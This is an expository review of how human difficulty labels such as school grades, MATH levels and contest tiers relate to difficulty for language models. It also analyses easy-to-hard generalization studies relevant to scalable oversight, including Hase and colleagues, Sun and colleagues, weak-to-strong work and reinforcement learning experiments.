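Kordi and colleagues measured the difficulty of each question by fitting the Rasch model to test results, with language models as the solvers. They used results for 5,611 models on ARC and 4,359 on MMLU-Pro from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of test results for open models. They then calculated the rank correlation between these difficulties and several human measures, including school grade and course level.

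Most of the correlations were weaker than 0.3. In ARC, all the human measures had weak positive correlations with difficulty for models. In MMLU-Pro, most correlations were close to zero or negative. A plot of the questions by grade shows roughly the same mix of easy and hard questions for models in every grade. Coarse labels can't explain the weak correlations, because ARC's grades could in principle reach a correlation of about 0.96.

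Hase and colleagues found something similar in the same study in which average accuracy fell with grade. They also calculated each question's difficulty from the probability that several smaller models assigned to the right answer, and this measure did not correlate strongly with the human measures.

An example from Kordi and colleagues suggests why people and models can find different questions hard. The question, labelled "postgraduate", comes from GPQA-Extended, a larger version of GPQA. It asks for a distinctive feature of High Power Impulse Magnetron Sputtering, a method of coating surfaces with thin films. The answer is that the method generates short, intense plasma pulses, which is close to what "High Power Impulse" means. Few people have studied the technique, so the label makes sense for people. But language models are trained on text about many specialist subjects, and the question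 is among the easiest tenth of the dataset for them.

### Why averages and single questions can disagree

Part of the explanation is that a single answer is either right or wrong, so it contains very little information about difficulty. Suppose a label divides a dataset into equal halves, and a model's accuracy is p₁ on the easy half, p₂ on the hard half and p overall. The correlation between the label and a correct answer is

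r = (p₂ − p₁) / (2 × √(p × (1 − p)))

If the model scores 80% on the easy half and 60% on the hard half, its overall accuracy p is 0.7 and the correlation between label and correctness is −0.2/0.92, or about −0.22. The model gets most of the hard questions right and a fifth of the easy ones wrong, so the label is a poor guide to whether it will answer a particular question correctly, even though a 20-point gap looks large in a chart.

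Even the steep declines in accuracy on HARP correspond to only moderate correlations. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 69% at level 1 to 5% at level 6. If each level had the same number of problems, the correlation between level and a correct answer would be about −0.49. Helzerman and colleagues found a weaker relationship when they tested six models on 1,000 HARP problems. Correctness accounted for 13.5% of the variation in level, a correlation of about −0.37. In Omni-MATH, it accounted for 4.7%, or about −0.22.

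This does not explain the results of Kordi and colleagues, because they based each question's difficulty on thousands of answers. If half of 5,611 independent models solved a question, the margin of error would be about 1.3 percentage points. Many models on the leaderboard are variants of one another, so the true margin is larger. But when Kordi and colleagues repeated the calculation with random subsets of the models, as small as a quarter of them, the order of the questions hardly changed (the rank correlation was at least 0.998). Two Qwen3 models left out of the calculation also did worse on the questions with higher difficulty scores.

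The weak correlations must therefore arise mostly because questions with the same label really do differ in difficulty. Suppose a label splits the questions into equal "easy" and "hard" halves and has a correlation of 0.2 with their difficulty for models, measured without error. The average difficulties of the halves then differ by about 0.4 standard deviations. If difficulty follows a bell curve within each half, a random "hard" question is harder than a random "easy" one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless label.

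With thousands of questions, a difference of this size is easy to see in the averages. A falling average therefore shows that a label is related to difficulty for models, but the relation may be weak. In easy-to-hard studies, splitting questions by a label with a correlation of 0.2 puts many questions that are hard for models in the easy training set.

### Which labels the leaderboard data can test

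A correlation can also be low because the questions cover only a narrow range of the label. MATH is the extreme case, because Kordi and colleagues used only level 5 problems. They confirm that they followed the leaderboard in this, and their 1,324 problems match Epoch AI's count of level 5 problems in the test set. With only one level, they could not compare MATH's levels with difficulty for models, so their results are not evidence against those levels.

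The same restriction may have weakened other correlations in MATH. The number of solution steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 in GSM8K but −0.08 in MATH. Step count may be a worse measure of difficulty for contest problems, where finding the right idea can matter more than carrying it out. Problems at a single level may also vary too little in difficulty to show the relationship.

Kordi and colleagues almost certainly used no Easy questions from ARC, because they describe their examples as "ARC-Challenge" and used 1,170 questions, two fewer than the Challenge test set contains. They therefore couldn't test the Easy and Challenge labels. The Challenge Set covers grades 3 to 9 in almost the same proportions as the Easy Set, so leaving out the Easy questions would hide a connection between grade and difficulty only if grade mattered much more among Easy questions than among Challenge ones.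 The leaderboard also probably showed models one answer option at a time, which would have made some questions hard for reasons unrelated to their grade.

MMLU-Pro includes both high school and college questions, but many of its 12,032 questions have neither label. It is also meant to be harder than MMLU, so it may contain few of the easiest high school questions, and the gap between the two levels could be smaller than in MMLU.

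| Dataset | Questions | Models | Labels that researchers can compare with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 1,170 | 5,611 | School grade, but only among Challenge questions |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 4,359 | High school and college |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 5,870 | Number of solution steps (there are no grades for single problems) |
| MATH | 1,324 | 4,437 | None of the levels, because all the problems are level 5 |

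Narrow range is thus a good explanation for MATH but not for ARC's grades. Kordi and colleagues provide fairly strong evidence that school grades are a poor guide to which questions are hard for models, somewhat weaker evidence that course levels are too, and no evidence about contest tiers. The best evidence on contest tiers is from HARP, where the levels clearly matter, at least for the models of 2024.

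### The Putnam problems

Helzerman and colleagues studied a narrower part of the contest scale, giving six models the 360 Putnam problems with AoPS ratings of 7 to 9, along with 1,000 problems each from HARP and Omni-MATH. The models were GPT-4o mini and five open models, four of which have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers recorded whether each answer was right, how long the solution was, and the probability of the solution's least likely token, which they used to measure the model's confidence.

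In the wider datasets, models tended to write longer solutions with less likely tokens for higher-level problems. The stronger correlations had absolute values of about 0.35 to 0.40. On the Putnam problems, the correlations of level with length and confidence were below 0.10. The models' accuracy was about the same at levels 7, 8 and 9, although people's scores fell steeply across those levels.

Some of the decrease in the correlations is expected, because levels 7 to 9 cover a narrower range than levels 1 to 6. If the levels within each range are equally common, the standard deviation is 1.7 for levels 1 to 6 and 0.8 for levels 7 to 9. By the usual formula for a restricted range, a correlation of 0.375 over levels 1 to 6 would shrink to about 0.19 over levels 7 to 9. That is still above 0.10, so the narrower range is probably only part of the explanation.

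The comparison with people is also uneven because a problem's human score is an average over many contestants, while a single model either solves the problem or doesn't. As in the example with 80% and 60%, this makes the correlation for a single model much weaker. But it can't explain why the models' average accuracy stayed flat from level 7 to level 9.

Accuracy was most likely flat because the models failed nearly every problem, which left little room for it to drop on harder ones. GPT-4o mini solved only 5% of HARP's level 6 problems, and the easiest Putnam problems have a rating of 7. None of the six models was a reasoning model like o1-mini, which solved 41% of the level 6 problems.

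Grading errors could also have hidden a real decline. Helzerman and colleagues graded answers with a language model that agrees with human graders 86% of the time. Suppose a model truly solves 10%, 5% and 2% of the problems at the three levels, and the grader misjudges 14% of correct answers and 14% of incorrect ones. The measured accuracy would be about 21%, 18% and 15%. A fivefold difference in true accuracy would look like a slight decline, and most of the answers marked as correct would be wrong.

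Finally, some of the problems may have been in the models' training data, as Yue and colleagues suspect for Llama. Putnam problems and solutions have been online for years, and a model can reproduce a memorized solution to a hard problem as easily as one to an easy problem.

The Putnam results therefore don't show that ratings from 7 to 9 are meaningless for language models. To test the ratings properly, researchers would need more reliable grading, problems that were not in the training data, and models that solve a substantial share of those problems but not nearly all.

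### Stronger models on the AIME and the olympiads

Epoch AI came closer to such a test in 2025. For each of its difficulty bands, it compared leading models' results on that year's AIME, USAMO and IMO problems. The problems were all new, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training.

| Rating | Problems | Results in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | AIME 1–13 | Several public models solved more than 95% at each rating |
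| 6 | AIME 14–15 | GPT-5 had the best score, 69% |
| 7 | Olympiad problems rated 5M–15M | GPT-5 solved more than 67%, and experimental models solved all three from the IMO |
| 8 | Olympiad problems rated 20M–35M | Experimental models solved both problems from the IMO, and xAI reported that Grok 4 Heavy had solved both from the USAMO |
| 9 | Olympiad problems rated 40M–50M | No model solved either of the two problems |

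The bands generally match where the models failed. Even within the AIME, GPT-5 did worse on the last two problems of each paper than on the first thirteen. Its failures at rating 6 were inconsistent, since it solved every problem at that rating at least once in four attempts.

The evidence is thin, however, with only four problems rated 6, four rated 8 and two rated 9. To get more data, Epoch AI gave two problems from the 2024 IMO to the public version of Google's Deep Think, which failed all ten attempts at each. One of them was rated 8, the same as two 2025 problems that Google's experimental version had solved. The public version was weaker overall (61% on the 2025 IMO, compared with 83%), so its failures may not reflect a fault in the ratings.

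Problems with the same rating can also differ in style. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI (2025) argued that Deep Think's results on the 2025 IMO problems rated 5M to 25M were not surprising, because a certain style of medium-difficulty IMO problem was already within its reach. Epoch AI also suggested that o3-mini, a much weaker model, was close to solving a USAMO problem rated 30M. If style matters this much, a model may solve one problem and fail another with the same rating.

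### Which labels still separate questions

In 2026, the leading models overtook most of the contest scale:

- **AIME:** Vals AI's *AIME*, a page of test results, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 98.1% as of April 2026. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because their scores are so close to the maximum.
- **USAMO:** GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on the 2026 problems, the equivalent of 40 points out of 42, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). A jury of three language models graded the proofs. The best models had scored close to zero a year earlier, shortly after the 2025 contest.
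- **IMO:** Systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote) got perfect scores on the 2026 problems, as InternetUA reports in *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so. In 2025, the systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had earned 35 points out of 42, according to the journalist Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

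Other systems may also have earned perfect scores. InternetUA also reports that an American investor gave the 2026 IMO problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and that all four scored 42 out of 42. The investor's test was informal, whereas Xiaohongshu submitted its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading.

The tiers from the AIME to the IMO therefore no longer separate the problems that the strongest models can solve from those they can't. The lower labels don't either, because the top levels of HARP and MATH are about as hard as the AIME or easier. If a model solves 98% of AIME problems, its accuracy can't differ much between level 1 and level 5 of MATH.

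In spring 2026, some very capable models still scored lower on the higher competition tier. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the AIME but 74% on the USAMO, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47% and the open model Step-3.5-Flash 45%. Part of Gemini's drop may be due to the answer format, because a model that finds the right idea but leaves a gap in its argument loses points only on the USAMO.

A label can put questions in the right order even when a model's scores barely differ between levels. In the Rasch model, the same step in difficulty that lowers one solver's chance of success from 50% to 12% lowers a much stronger solver's chance only from 99.8% to 98.2%. Researchers would need about 650 problems at each difficulty level to detect this smaller difference reliably, and the AIME has only 30 a year. Differences are also small for a weak model, whose chance might fall from 1.8% to 0.2%. The six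 models that attempted the Putnam problems may have been this weak.

Other signals, such as solution length, may reveal differences that accuracy no longer shows. All ten models that Yue and colleagues tested wrote longer solutions to higher-level problems, and the trend was similar for only the problems that a model had solved. But length is an imperfect substitute, because a long solution may reflect tedious calculation or the style of solutions in the training data. Human solutions in HARP also get longer at higher levels, and Yue and colleagues suggest that models may have learned this pattern from such text. Helzerman and colleagues combined length with correctness, confidence and features of the problem's text, but still accounted for only 30% of the variation in HARP's levels and 18% in Omni-MATH's.

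## Training on low levels and testing on high ones

School grades and course levels poorly predict which questions a language model will get wrong, but the best-known easy-to-hard studies sorted their questions by ready-made labels. Hase and colleagues relied partly on school grades and course levels, and Sun and colleagues used the difficulty levels in MATH. Both studies found that training on easy questions helps considerably on hard ones.

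### Why researchers chose these labels

Hase and colleagues define difficulty by people's ability to answer. They call this "a more realistic and important setting" than difficulty for models when the two may not agree. By this reasoning, the label should show where human supervisors start to make mistakes, which a school grade does only roughly, and the grade's weak correlation with difficulty for models isn't a fault in itself.

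Sun and colleagues give a more practical reason. They chose MATH because it explicitly sorts its problems into five levels. The ratio of problems across levels 1 to 5 is roughly 1:2:2:3:3, so a cut between levels 3 and 4 puts about 45% of the problems in the easy group and 55% in the hard one. They mention this balance as an advantage of the split but don't argue that difficulty jumps between levels 3 and 4.

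Ready-made labels also save researchers the work of making and checking new ones. For *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 pick the easier question from each pair and turned its choices into difficulty ratings. They checked these against the levels in MATH and the ratings of chess puzzles. GPT-4's ratings matched well on reasoning tasks such as MATH. On some language tasks, it tended to rate long questions as hard, even though the extra context may have made them easier for small models.

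Finally, exam and contest questions come with checked answers, which an easy-to-hard study needs for training as well as for the test.

Researchers also use school grades to describe how far they want models to generalize. Burns and colleagues write that they are aiming for "huge leaps in generalization", and compare these to a third-grade-level supervisor training a twelfth-grade-level model. Hase and colleagues cite this as a call to study gaps as large as third to twelfth grade, and point out that their own largest gap runs from third grade to college. But the grades in the original comparison describe the supervisor and the model, not the questions. A third-grader who marks a twelfth-grader's work will make many mistakes, while the third-grade questions in Hase and colleagues' study all came with correct answers. Burns and colleagues suggest a more literal test, in which third-graders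 would supervise the strongest models.

### From school science to college science

Hase and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama-2-70b, which they trained in three ways:

- **Prompting:** The prompt contained ten questions with answers, and the model itself stayed the same.
- **Linear probe:** The model's internal state after reading a question and one of its answer options is a long list of numbers. The researchers trained a simple classifier to turn this list into a score, and took the option with the highest score as the answer.
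- **QLoRA:** This is an inexpensive form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones alone.

The probe and QLoRA used 160 training questions. Hase and colleagues repeated each experiment five times with different random training questions and averaged the results. The prompts listed all four answer options, which prevented the distortion that occurs when each prompt contains only one option.

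They summarised each experiment with a ratio called the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR):

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions. "Easy" and "Hard" are the model's scores after training on easy or hard questions, and "Unsupervised" is its zero-shot score. If a model scores 50% zero-shot, 58% after training on hard questions and 57% after training on easy ones, the SGR is 7/8, or 88%.

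With prompting, the SGR was between 70% and 100% on every measure of human difficulty in their main results:

| Dataset | Easy questions | Hard questions | SGR | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% | 86% to 106% |
| ARC | Difficulty score 1 | Difficulty score 3 | 98% | 62% to 134% |
| ARC | Simpler kinds of thinking | More complex kinds of thinking | 100% | 80% to 120% |
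| MMLU | High school | College | 97% | 38% to 156% |
| GSM8K | 2–3 solution steps | 6–11 solution steps | 79% | 19% to 139% |
| StrategyQA (yes/no trivia) | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts to combine | 72% | −21% to 165% |

The best estimates range from 70% to 100%, but most of the confidence intervals are much wider. The result for ARC's grades is precise. For MMLU, training on easy data could be anywhere from less than half as useful as training on hard data to considerably more useful.

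QLoRA also gave an SGR of 70% to 100% on ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA. On MMLU, the SGR with prompting was close to 100% for Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so it depended little on model size.

### What the ratio hides

The intervals are wide partly because the SGR divides by the gain from hard training, which can be small. The smaller the gain, the more a given shortfall from easy training lowers the SGR. Suppose easy training scores two points below hard training. If hard training adds ten points to the zero-shot score, the SGR is 8/10, or 80%. If it adds only two, the SGR is 0/2, or 0%.

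The gains in this study were not large. When Hase and colleagues put ten random questions of any difficulty in the prompt and tested on the whole dataset, accuracy rose from 85.9% to 91.8% on ARC and from 48.3% to 56.8% on MMLU. If the gain on college questions was also about 8.5 points, each point of accuracy corresponds to about 12 points of SGR. With 603 college questions, chance alone can shift accuracy by a point or two.

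Errors in the labels also push the ratio toward 100%. Suppose training on truly easy questions adds 5 points and training on truly hard ones adds 10, so the true SGR is 50%. Now suppose half the questions are truly easy and half truly hard, and the label puts 40% of each half in the wrong group, which gives it a correlation of 0.2 with the true split. If the effect of a mixed training set is the weighted average of the two effects, the "easy" group adds 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points and the "hard" group adds 8. The measured SGR is 7/8, or 88%. A high SGR for neighbouring school levels may therefore partly reflect how much the levels overlap in difficulty.

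### Wider gaps

A wider gap between the training and test questions should reduce this problem. Hase and colleagues also tested Llama-2-70b on college questions using prompts with questions from below high school level. The SGR was 97% with high school questions, 74% with eighth-grade ARC questions, and 57% with third-grade ARC questions.

The drop from 97% to 74% is hard to interpret because the dataset changes along with the level. The high school questions come from MMLU, like the college questions, while the eighth-grade questions come from ARC and cover different topics. The drop from 74% to 57% is easier to interpret because both sets of examples come from ARC. But if the full gain was about 8.5 points, this 17-point drop in SGR corresponds to about 1.5 points of accuracy, or nine of the 603 college questions.

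Chess provides a test with a much wider difficulty gap and a better difficulty label. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family on easy Lichess puzzles, usually 50,000 of them, and tested the models on puzzles rated above 2000. By the usual rating formula, a player who solves half the puzzles rated 1300 would solve about 2% of those rated 2000.

On these hard puzzles, the models did about as well as they had zero-shot, or slightly worse. If training on hard puzzles helped at all, the SGR was around zero or below. Training on easy puzzles did often improve the models' performance on puzzles well above their training range, up to a rating of 1500 or higher. Chess differs from school science in many ways, so this doesn't refute the results on ARC and MMLU, but it does suggest that those results depend on a fairly narrow gap in difficulty between the training and test questions.

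### What ten easy questions can teach

Ten third-grade questions can't teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues think the examples bring out knowledge the model already has, and they explicitly do not conclude that it learns entirely new skills. Their MMLU results fit this explanation, since ten examples in a prompt led to a higher score (56.8%) than fine-tuning on 160 questions with QLoRA (52.8%).

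Hase and colleagues tested whether the examples only show the model the format of the task by writing prompts with trivial questions in the same format, such as what colour the sky is when it's sunny. They compared these prompts with easy and hard ones on MMLU and StrategyQA, using two models. In three of the four comparisons, the best prompt was significantly better than the others, so the content of the examples evidently mattered as well as their format.

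They also studied whether training on easy questions could be the better choice in practice. In one set of experiments, they assumed that a hard question costs twice as much to collect as an easy one, so the same budget pays for 40 easy questions or 20 hard ones. With linear probes, the easy questions more often than not gave better results on the hard test. In another set, they deliberately made some of the training answers wrong, at twice the rate for hard questions. On MMLU, training on easy questions worked better once 10% of the easy answers and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

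The experiment with wrong answers is especially relevant to scalable oversight because it doesn't depend on people labeling hard questions correctly. But Hase and colleagues introduced the errors themselves, and real experts' mistakes may follow patterns that a model can learn.

### MATH levels 1 to 3 against levels 4 and 5

Sun and colleagues used the 7-billion and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, an open model with extra training on mathematical text. They tested them on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from all five levels.

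MATH's own solutions skip many steps, so the researchers trained on solutions written by stronger language models. One set, PRM800K, came from a version of GPT-4, and people had marked the individual steps as right or wrong. The other, MetaMath, came from ChatGPT. The study's "human supervision" was therefore partly simulated.

They first fine-tuned generators, which are models that write solutions. These are the percentages of all 500 problems that the generators solved with one attempt each:

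| Generator | Training solutions | Trained on levels 1–3 | Trained on all levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma 7b | PRM800K | 19.8 | 20.6 |
| Llemma 7b | MetaMath | 30.0 | 31.4 |
| Llemma 34b | PRM800K | 24.8 | 25.6 |
| Llemma 34b | MetaMath | 32.2 | 35.4 |

Training on all levels was always better, by 0.8 to 3.2 points. Some of this advantage may come from the amount of data, because the full set includes both easy and hard problems and has about twice as many MATH problems. Hase and colleagues' study, by contrast, compared easy and hard training sets of the same size.

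The scores on all 500 problems are also a misleading measure of easy-to-hard generalization, because nearly half of those problems are easy. On levels 4 and 5 alone, the 7b model trained on MetaMath solved 14.9% after easy training and 13.7% after full training. With PRM800K, the scores were 12.2% and 9.9%. Full training scored higher overall only because it did better on the easy problems.

The percentages imply that MATH500 has 262 problems at levels 4 and 5, so 14.9% and 13.7% correspond to 39 and 36 problems. A difference of three problems could easily be due to chance. Training only on levels 4 and 5 gave 15.3%, or 40 problems. The results give no sign that training on easy problems is much worse for solving hard ones, at least for a model that fails most of them either way, but they don't show that it is better.

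### Reward models trained on easy problems

Sun and colleagues based their study on the idea that checking a solution is easier than writing one, so the ability to check may carry over better from easy problems to hard ones. They trained reward models, which score solutions, on levels 1 to 3. Some of the models judge each step, some judge the whole solution, and some do both.

The simplest use of a reward model is re-ranking. The generator writes many solutions to the same problem, and the reward model helps to select an answer. In the method that worked best, weighted voting, each answer's total is the sum of the scores of all the solutions that reach it:

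total(answer) = sum of score(solution) over the solutions with that answer

One of their examples is a level 5 problem about a robot that takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to travel the length of a hallway. The robot moves at 400 metres per hour, so the hallway is 10 metres long. The generator gave the wrong answer 36 in 139 solutions and the right answer in 99, so a simple majority vote would choose 36. But the reward model gave low scores to most of the wrong solutions, and the total score was 23.7 for the answer 10 and 11.3 for the answer 36.

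With 1,024 solutions per problem, re-ranking raised the 34b model's score on MATH500 to 52.5%. Majority voting over 256 solutions gave 46.0% with PRM800K and 43.4% with MetaMath. Sun and colleagues report that weighted voting beat majority voting by more on the harder problems, which is their best evidence that checking generalizes better than writing. But re-ranking can only choose among answers the generator produced, and for many level 5 problems, none of those was correct.

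A reward model can also guide reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the highly scored attempts more likely. The model can then practise on hard problems without anyone supplying the answers. Sun and colleagues tried this with the 7b model:

| Training with MetaMath solutions | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on all levels | 51.7 | 13.7 | 31.4 |
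| Fine-tuning on levels 1–3 | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on levels 1–3 with known answers | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on all levels with known answers | 50.8 | 13.4 | 31.2 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on all levels with a reward model trained on levels 1–3 | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

The score of 28.8% for fine-tuning on levels 1 to 3 is lower than the 30.0% in the earlier table, although both seem to be for the same model. Sun and colleagues don't explain the difference.

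They emphasise that the final score of 34.0% beats the previous best result for such a model, 33.0%, which used supervision at all levels. But most of the improvement was on easy problems. When its score rose from 28.8% to 34.0%, the model solved 26 more problems, 23 at levels 1 to 3 and three at levels 4 and 5. With PRM800K, the score rose from 19.8% to 29.4%, or 48 more problems, seven of them hard. This is good evidence that the method works on MATH as a whole, but weak evidence about hard problems.

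With PRM800K and known answers, a model trained by reinforcement learning only on hard problems (levels 4 and 5) solved 9.2% of hard problems, while one trained on levels 1 to 3 solved 14.1%. A model that rarely solves its training problems gets few rewards to learn from.

Sun and colleagues repeated part of the study on APPS, a set of programming problems labelled "introductory", "interview" or "competition". They fine-tuned a 34b model on introductory problems only and used a reward model trained on the same problems to choose the best of 16 programs. The chosen programs passed every test on 10.7% of the interview problems and 3% of the competition problems. A model trained on all three kinds, with a single attempt at each problem, passed on 5% and 2%. Much of the gain may come from the extra attempts. The difference on competition problems is also just one problem, since there were only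 100 of them.

### How the models compare with today's

Both studies are from 2024, and their models are weak by current standards. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, tested several newer open models before and after reinforcement learning on problems from GSM8K and MATH:

| Model | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma 34b, trained on levels 1–3 | 32.2 | – | – |
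| Llemma 34b with re-ranking | 52.5 | – | – |
| Qwen-2.5-7B before reinforcement learning | 64.6 | 30.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B after | 78.2 | 62.5 | 15.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B after | 82.4 | 67.5 | 27.2 |

Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved more of MATH500 than the 34-billion-parameter Llemma model did with 1,024 attempts and a reward model. The Qwen models are far behind the leading models of 2026, which solve nearly every AIME problem.

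Levels 4 and 5 of MATH are now too easy to serve as the hard side of an experiment on those leading models. The models' zero-shot scores would be so high that training on hard problems could add almost nothing, which would leave the denominator of the SGR close to zero. Studies that still use these labels therefore mostly train small models.

### Reinforcement learning by level

The recent studies mostly concern mathematics, where a program can check the answers. In the usual method, GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times and earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

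advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If every attempt at a problem fails, or every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing from that problem because all the results are the same.

Zeng and colleagues used this method to compare three training sets of about 8,000 problems each. The easy set combined GSM8K with level 1 of MATH, the medium set had levels 1 to 4, and the hard set had levels 3 to 5. They measured average accuracy on six tests, from GSM8K up to the AIME.

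Mistral-7B did worse as its training problems got harder, and when it trained on the hard set its answers became longer without becoming more accurate. Qwen-2.5-7B, trained on the same sets, did best with the hard one and worst with the easy one. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the training problems must suit the model's existing ability.

The formula helps explain this. Before training, Mistral-7B solved 4.2% of MATH500. At that rate, it has a 29% chance of at least one success in eight attempts at a problem, so it would learn nothing from most problems. Its chances would be lower still at levels 3 to 5. Qwen-2.5-7B, which started at 64.6%, would usually have both right and wrong attempts to compare.

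Levels 3 and 4 are in both the medium and the hard set, and most of the easy set comes from GSM8K, so the comparison is partly between datasets. But these flaws affect both models equally, so they can't explain why the sets had opposite effects on them. A problem's MATH level is therefore a poor guide to how useful it will be for training unless one also knows how strong the model is.

Zeng and colleagues also found evidence that training on MATH generalizes to contests. After they trained Mistral-Small-24B on levels 3 to 5, its score rose from 17.5% to 45.0% on the AMC 2023 problems and from 0.5% to 13.1% on the AIME 2024. This isn't a strict easy-to-hard test, because MATH's level 5 includes older AIME problems.

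### Contest tiers as the test

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also uses contest tiers to measure the effect of training. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards that a program can check.) The study trained Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO on easy or hard subsets of MATH:

| Model | Training problems | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 |
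|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 65.0 | 39.8 | 3.3 |
| 1.5B | Easy | 70.4 | 42.2 | 6.7 |
| 1.5B | Hard | 67.2 | 38.6 | 10.0 |
| 7B | Easy | 73.8 | 55.4 | 20.0 |
| 7B | Hard | 73.2 | 56.6 | 23.3 |

Easy training gave slightly better scores on MATH500, and hard training gave better scores on the AIME. The AIME result is weak evidence of a pattern, because the difference in both models is only one of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 set. The AMC scores fit a set of 83 problems, so the differences there are three problems in one model and one in the other.

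The smaller model's results also show how the SGR can be misleading. On the AMC, easy training raised the score by 2.4 points and hard training lowered it by 1.2, so the SGR is 2.4/−1.2, or −200%, which looks poor even though easy training did better. On the AIME, the SGR is 50% because the model solved one more problem after easy training and two more after hard training.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) uses a cleaner design, training a separate model on each of five levels and testing every model on all five. The model trained on level 1 solved 52.0% of level 5 problems, while the one trained on level 5 solved 94.5% of level 1 problems. The study calls this asymmetric generalization, meaning that training on hard problems carries over to easy ones better than the reverse.

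These two numbers aren't enough to establish that, because level 1 problems are easier for any model. The fair comparison is between models trained on different levels and tested on the same one. The study reports that accuracy fell especially sharply for the models trained on levels 1 and 2, which is better evidence. A language model apparently assigned the levels, using descriptions such as "application of abstract concepts", so the results don't directly concern MATH's own levels.

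Further training on hard problems doesn't always help with hard tests either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) trained a Qwen model on a full dataset, then trained it further on either the harder problems alone or a mixture of easy and hard ones. The second stage improved results on GSM8K and MATH500 but lowered them on more difficult tests. When the researchers added partial solutions to the hard problems, the model improved on every test. This fits the explanation that a model learns little from problems it almost never solves.

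### Difficulty set by a program

Some studies avoid the question of whether a label is right by generating problems of controlled complexity. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on complexity levels 1 and 2 consistently improved results at level 3, but the gains levelled off after that. On problems about greatest common divisors, for example, accuracy at level 3 rose from 6% to 10%. At level 5, it stayed at 3%, even after training on levels 1 to 4.

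*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) measures complexity by the size of the graph that represents a problem. Training only on small graphs improved results on large ones with every method it compares except ordinary fine-tuning, and GRPO did best. Accuracy still fell as the graphs grew.

A more complex problem isn't necessarily harder for people, since a larger problem of the same kind may only take longer. But mislabelled questions aren't a problem in these experiments, and the results match the chess results: the benefit of training on easy problems shrinks as the gap between training and test levels widens.

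Other reinforcement learning studies train on MATH but do not sort its problems by level. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) and *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) group the problems by how often a model solves them. *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* (2026) estimates difficulty during training and uses the levels only as an outside reference.

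### Hard for students, with known answers

One objection to all these studies is that their hard questions have known answers, while scalable oversight is mainly about tasks whose answers nobody knows.

Hase and colleagues reply that they had to use questions with known answers because they could not have scored the test otherwise. That is true, but the limitation remains. They also argue that their range, from third grade to college, is wide enough to be relevant to later work that defines "easy" and "hard" differently. This argument depends on the trend continuing past college level, and their own results get worse as the gap between training and test levels grows.

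Sun and colleagues tried to simulate unsolved problems by hiding the answers to hard ones. In their main experiments, neither the model nor the reward model sees those answers during training. The researchers compare this to having many solved problems alongside great open ones, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous math problems each with a million-dollar prize.

Hiding the answers reproduces the lack of supervision, but MATH's level 5 problems have short solutions that use known methods, and most of them are only of medium difficulty on HARP's scale. Training a reward model on levels 1 to 3 probably covers most of the kinds of steps that a level 5 solution needs. A research problem may need kinds of steps that nobody has judged before.

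The hard questions, or something close to them, may also have been in the models' training data. Hase and colleagues could not rule this out for any of their four datasets, and they admit that the models may be repeating memorized answers to hard questions instead of generalizing from easy ones.

A model that has memorised the answers to hard questions may not reliably give them when asked without examples, so its zero-shot score wouldn't necessarily be high. Ten easy questions may be enough to make it give those answers, and ten hard questions would have the same effect. The SGR would then be close to 100%, although the model had learned nothing about how to solve hard problems.

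Burns and colleagues discuss a broader version of this problem, which they call "pretraining leakage". Even if a model has never seen the exact question, it has read many texts in which people answer similar ones correctly. A model with abilities beyond any human's couldn't have learned them from such text, and those abilities may be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage makes prompting look better than fine-tuning. Prompting scored highest on ARC and MMLU in Hase and colleagues' study.

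Both groups of researchers would accept that easy or weak supervision mainly brings out what a model already knows. Burns and colleagues consider this a reason for hope, because supervisors then don't have to teach a model anything they can't do themselves. The two groups disagree about whether knowledge that isn't in human text would be as easy to bring out.

Burns and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that a model might outperform the weaker model that labels its training data, even without having read any answers beforehand. They took an image model that had never seen category labels and trained a simple classifier on its internal state, using labels from a much weaker model that was right 56.6% of the time. The classifier was right 64.2% of the time, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels, so it recovered 42% of the gap. But the experiment used partly wrong labels for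 all images rather than correct labels for easy ones, and people can label these images themselves.

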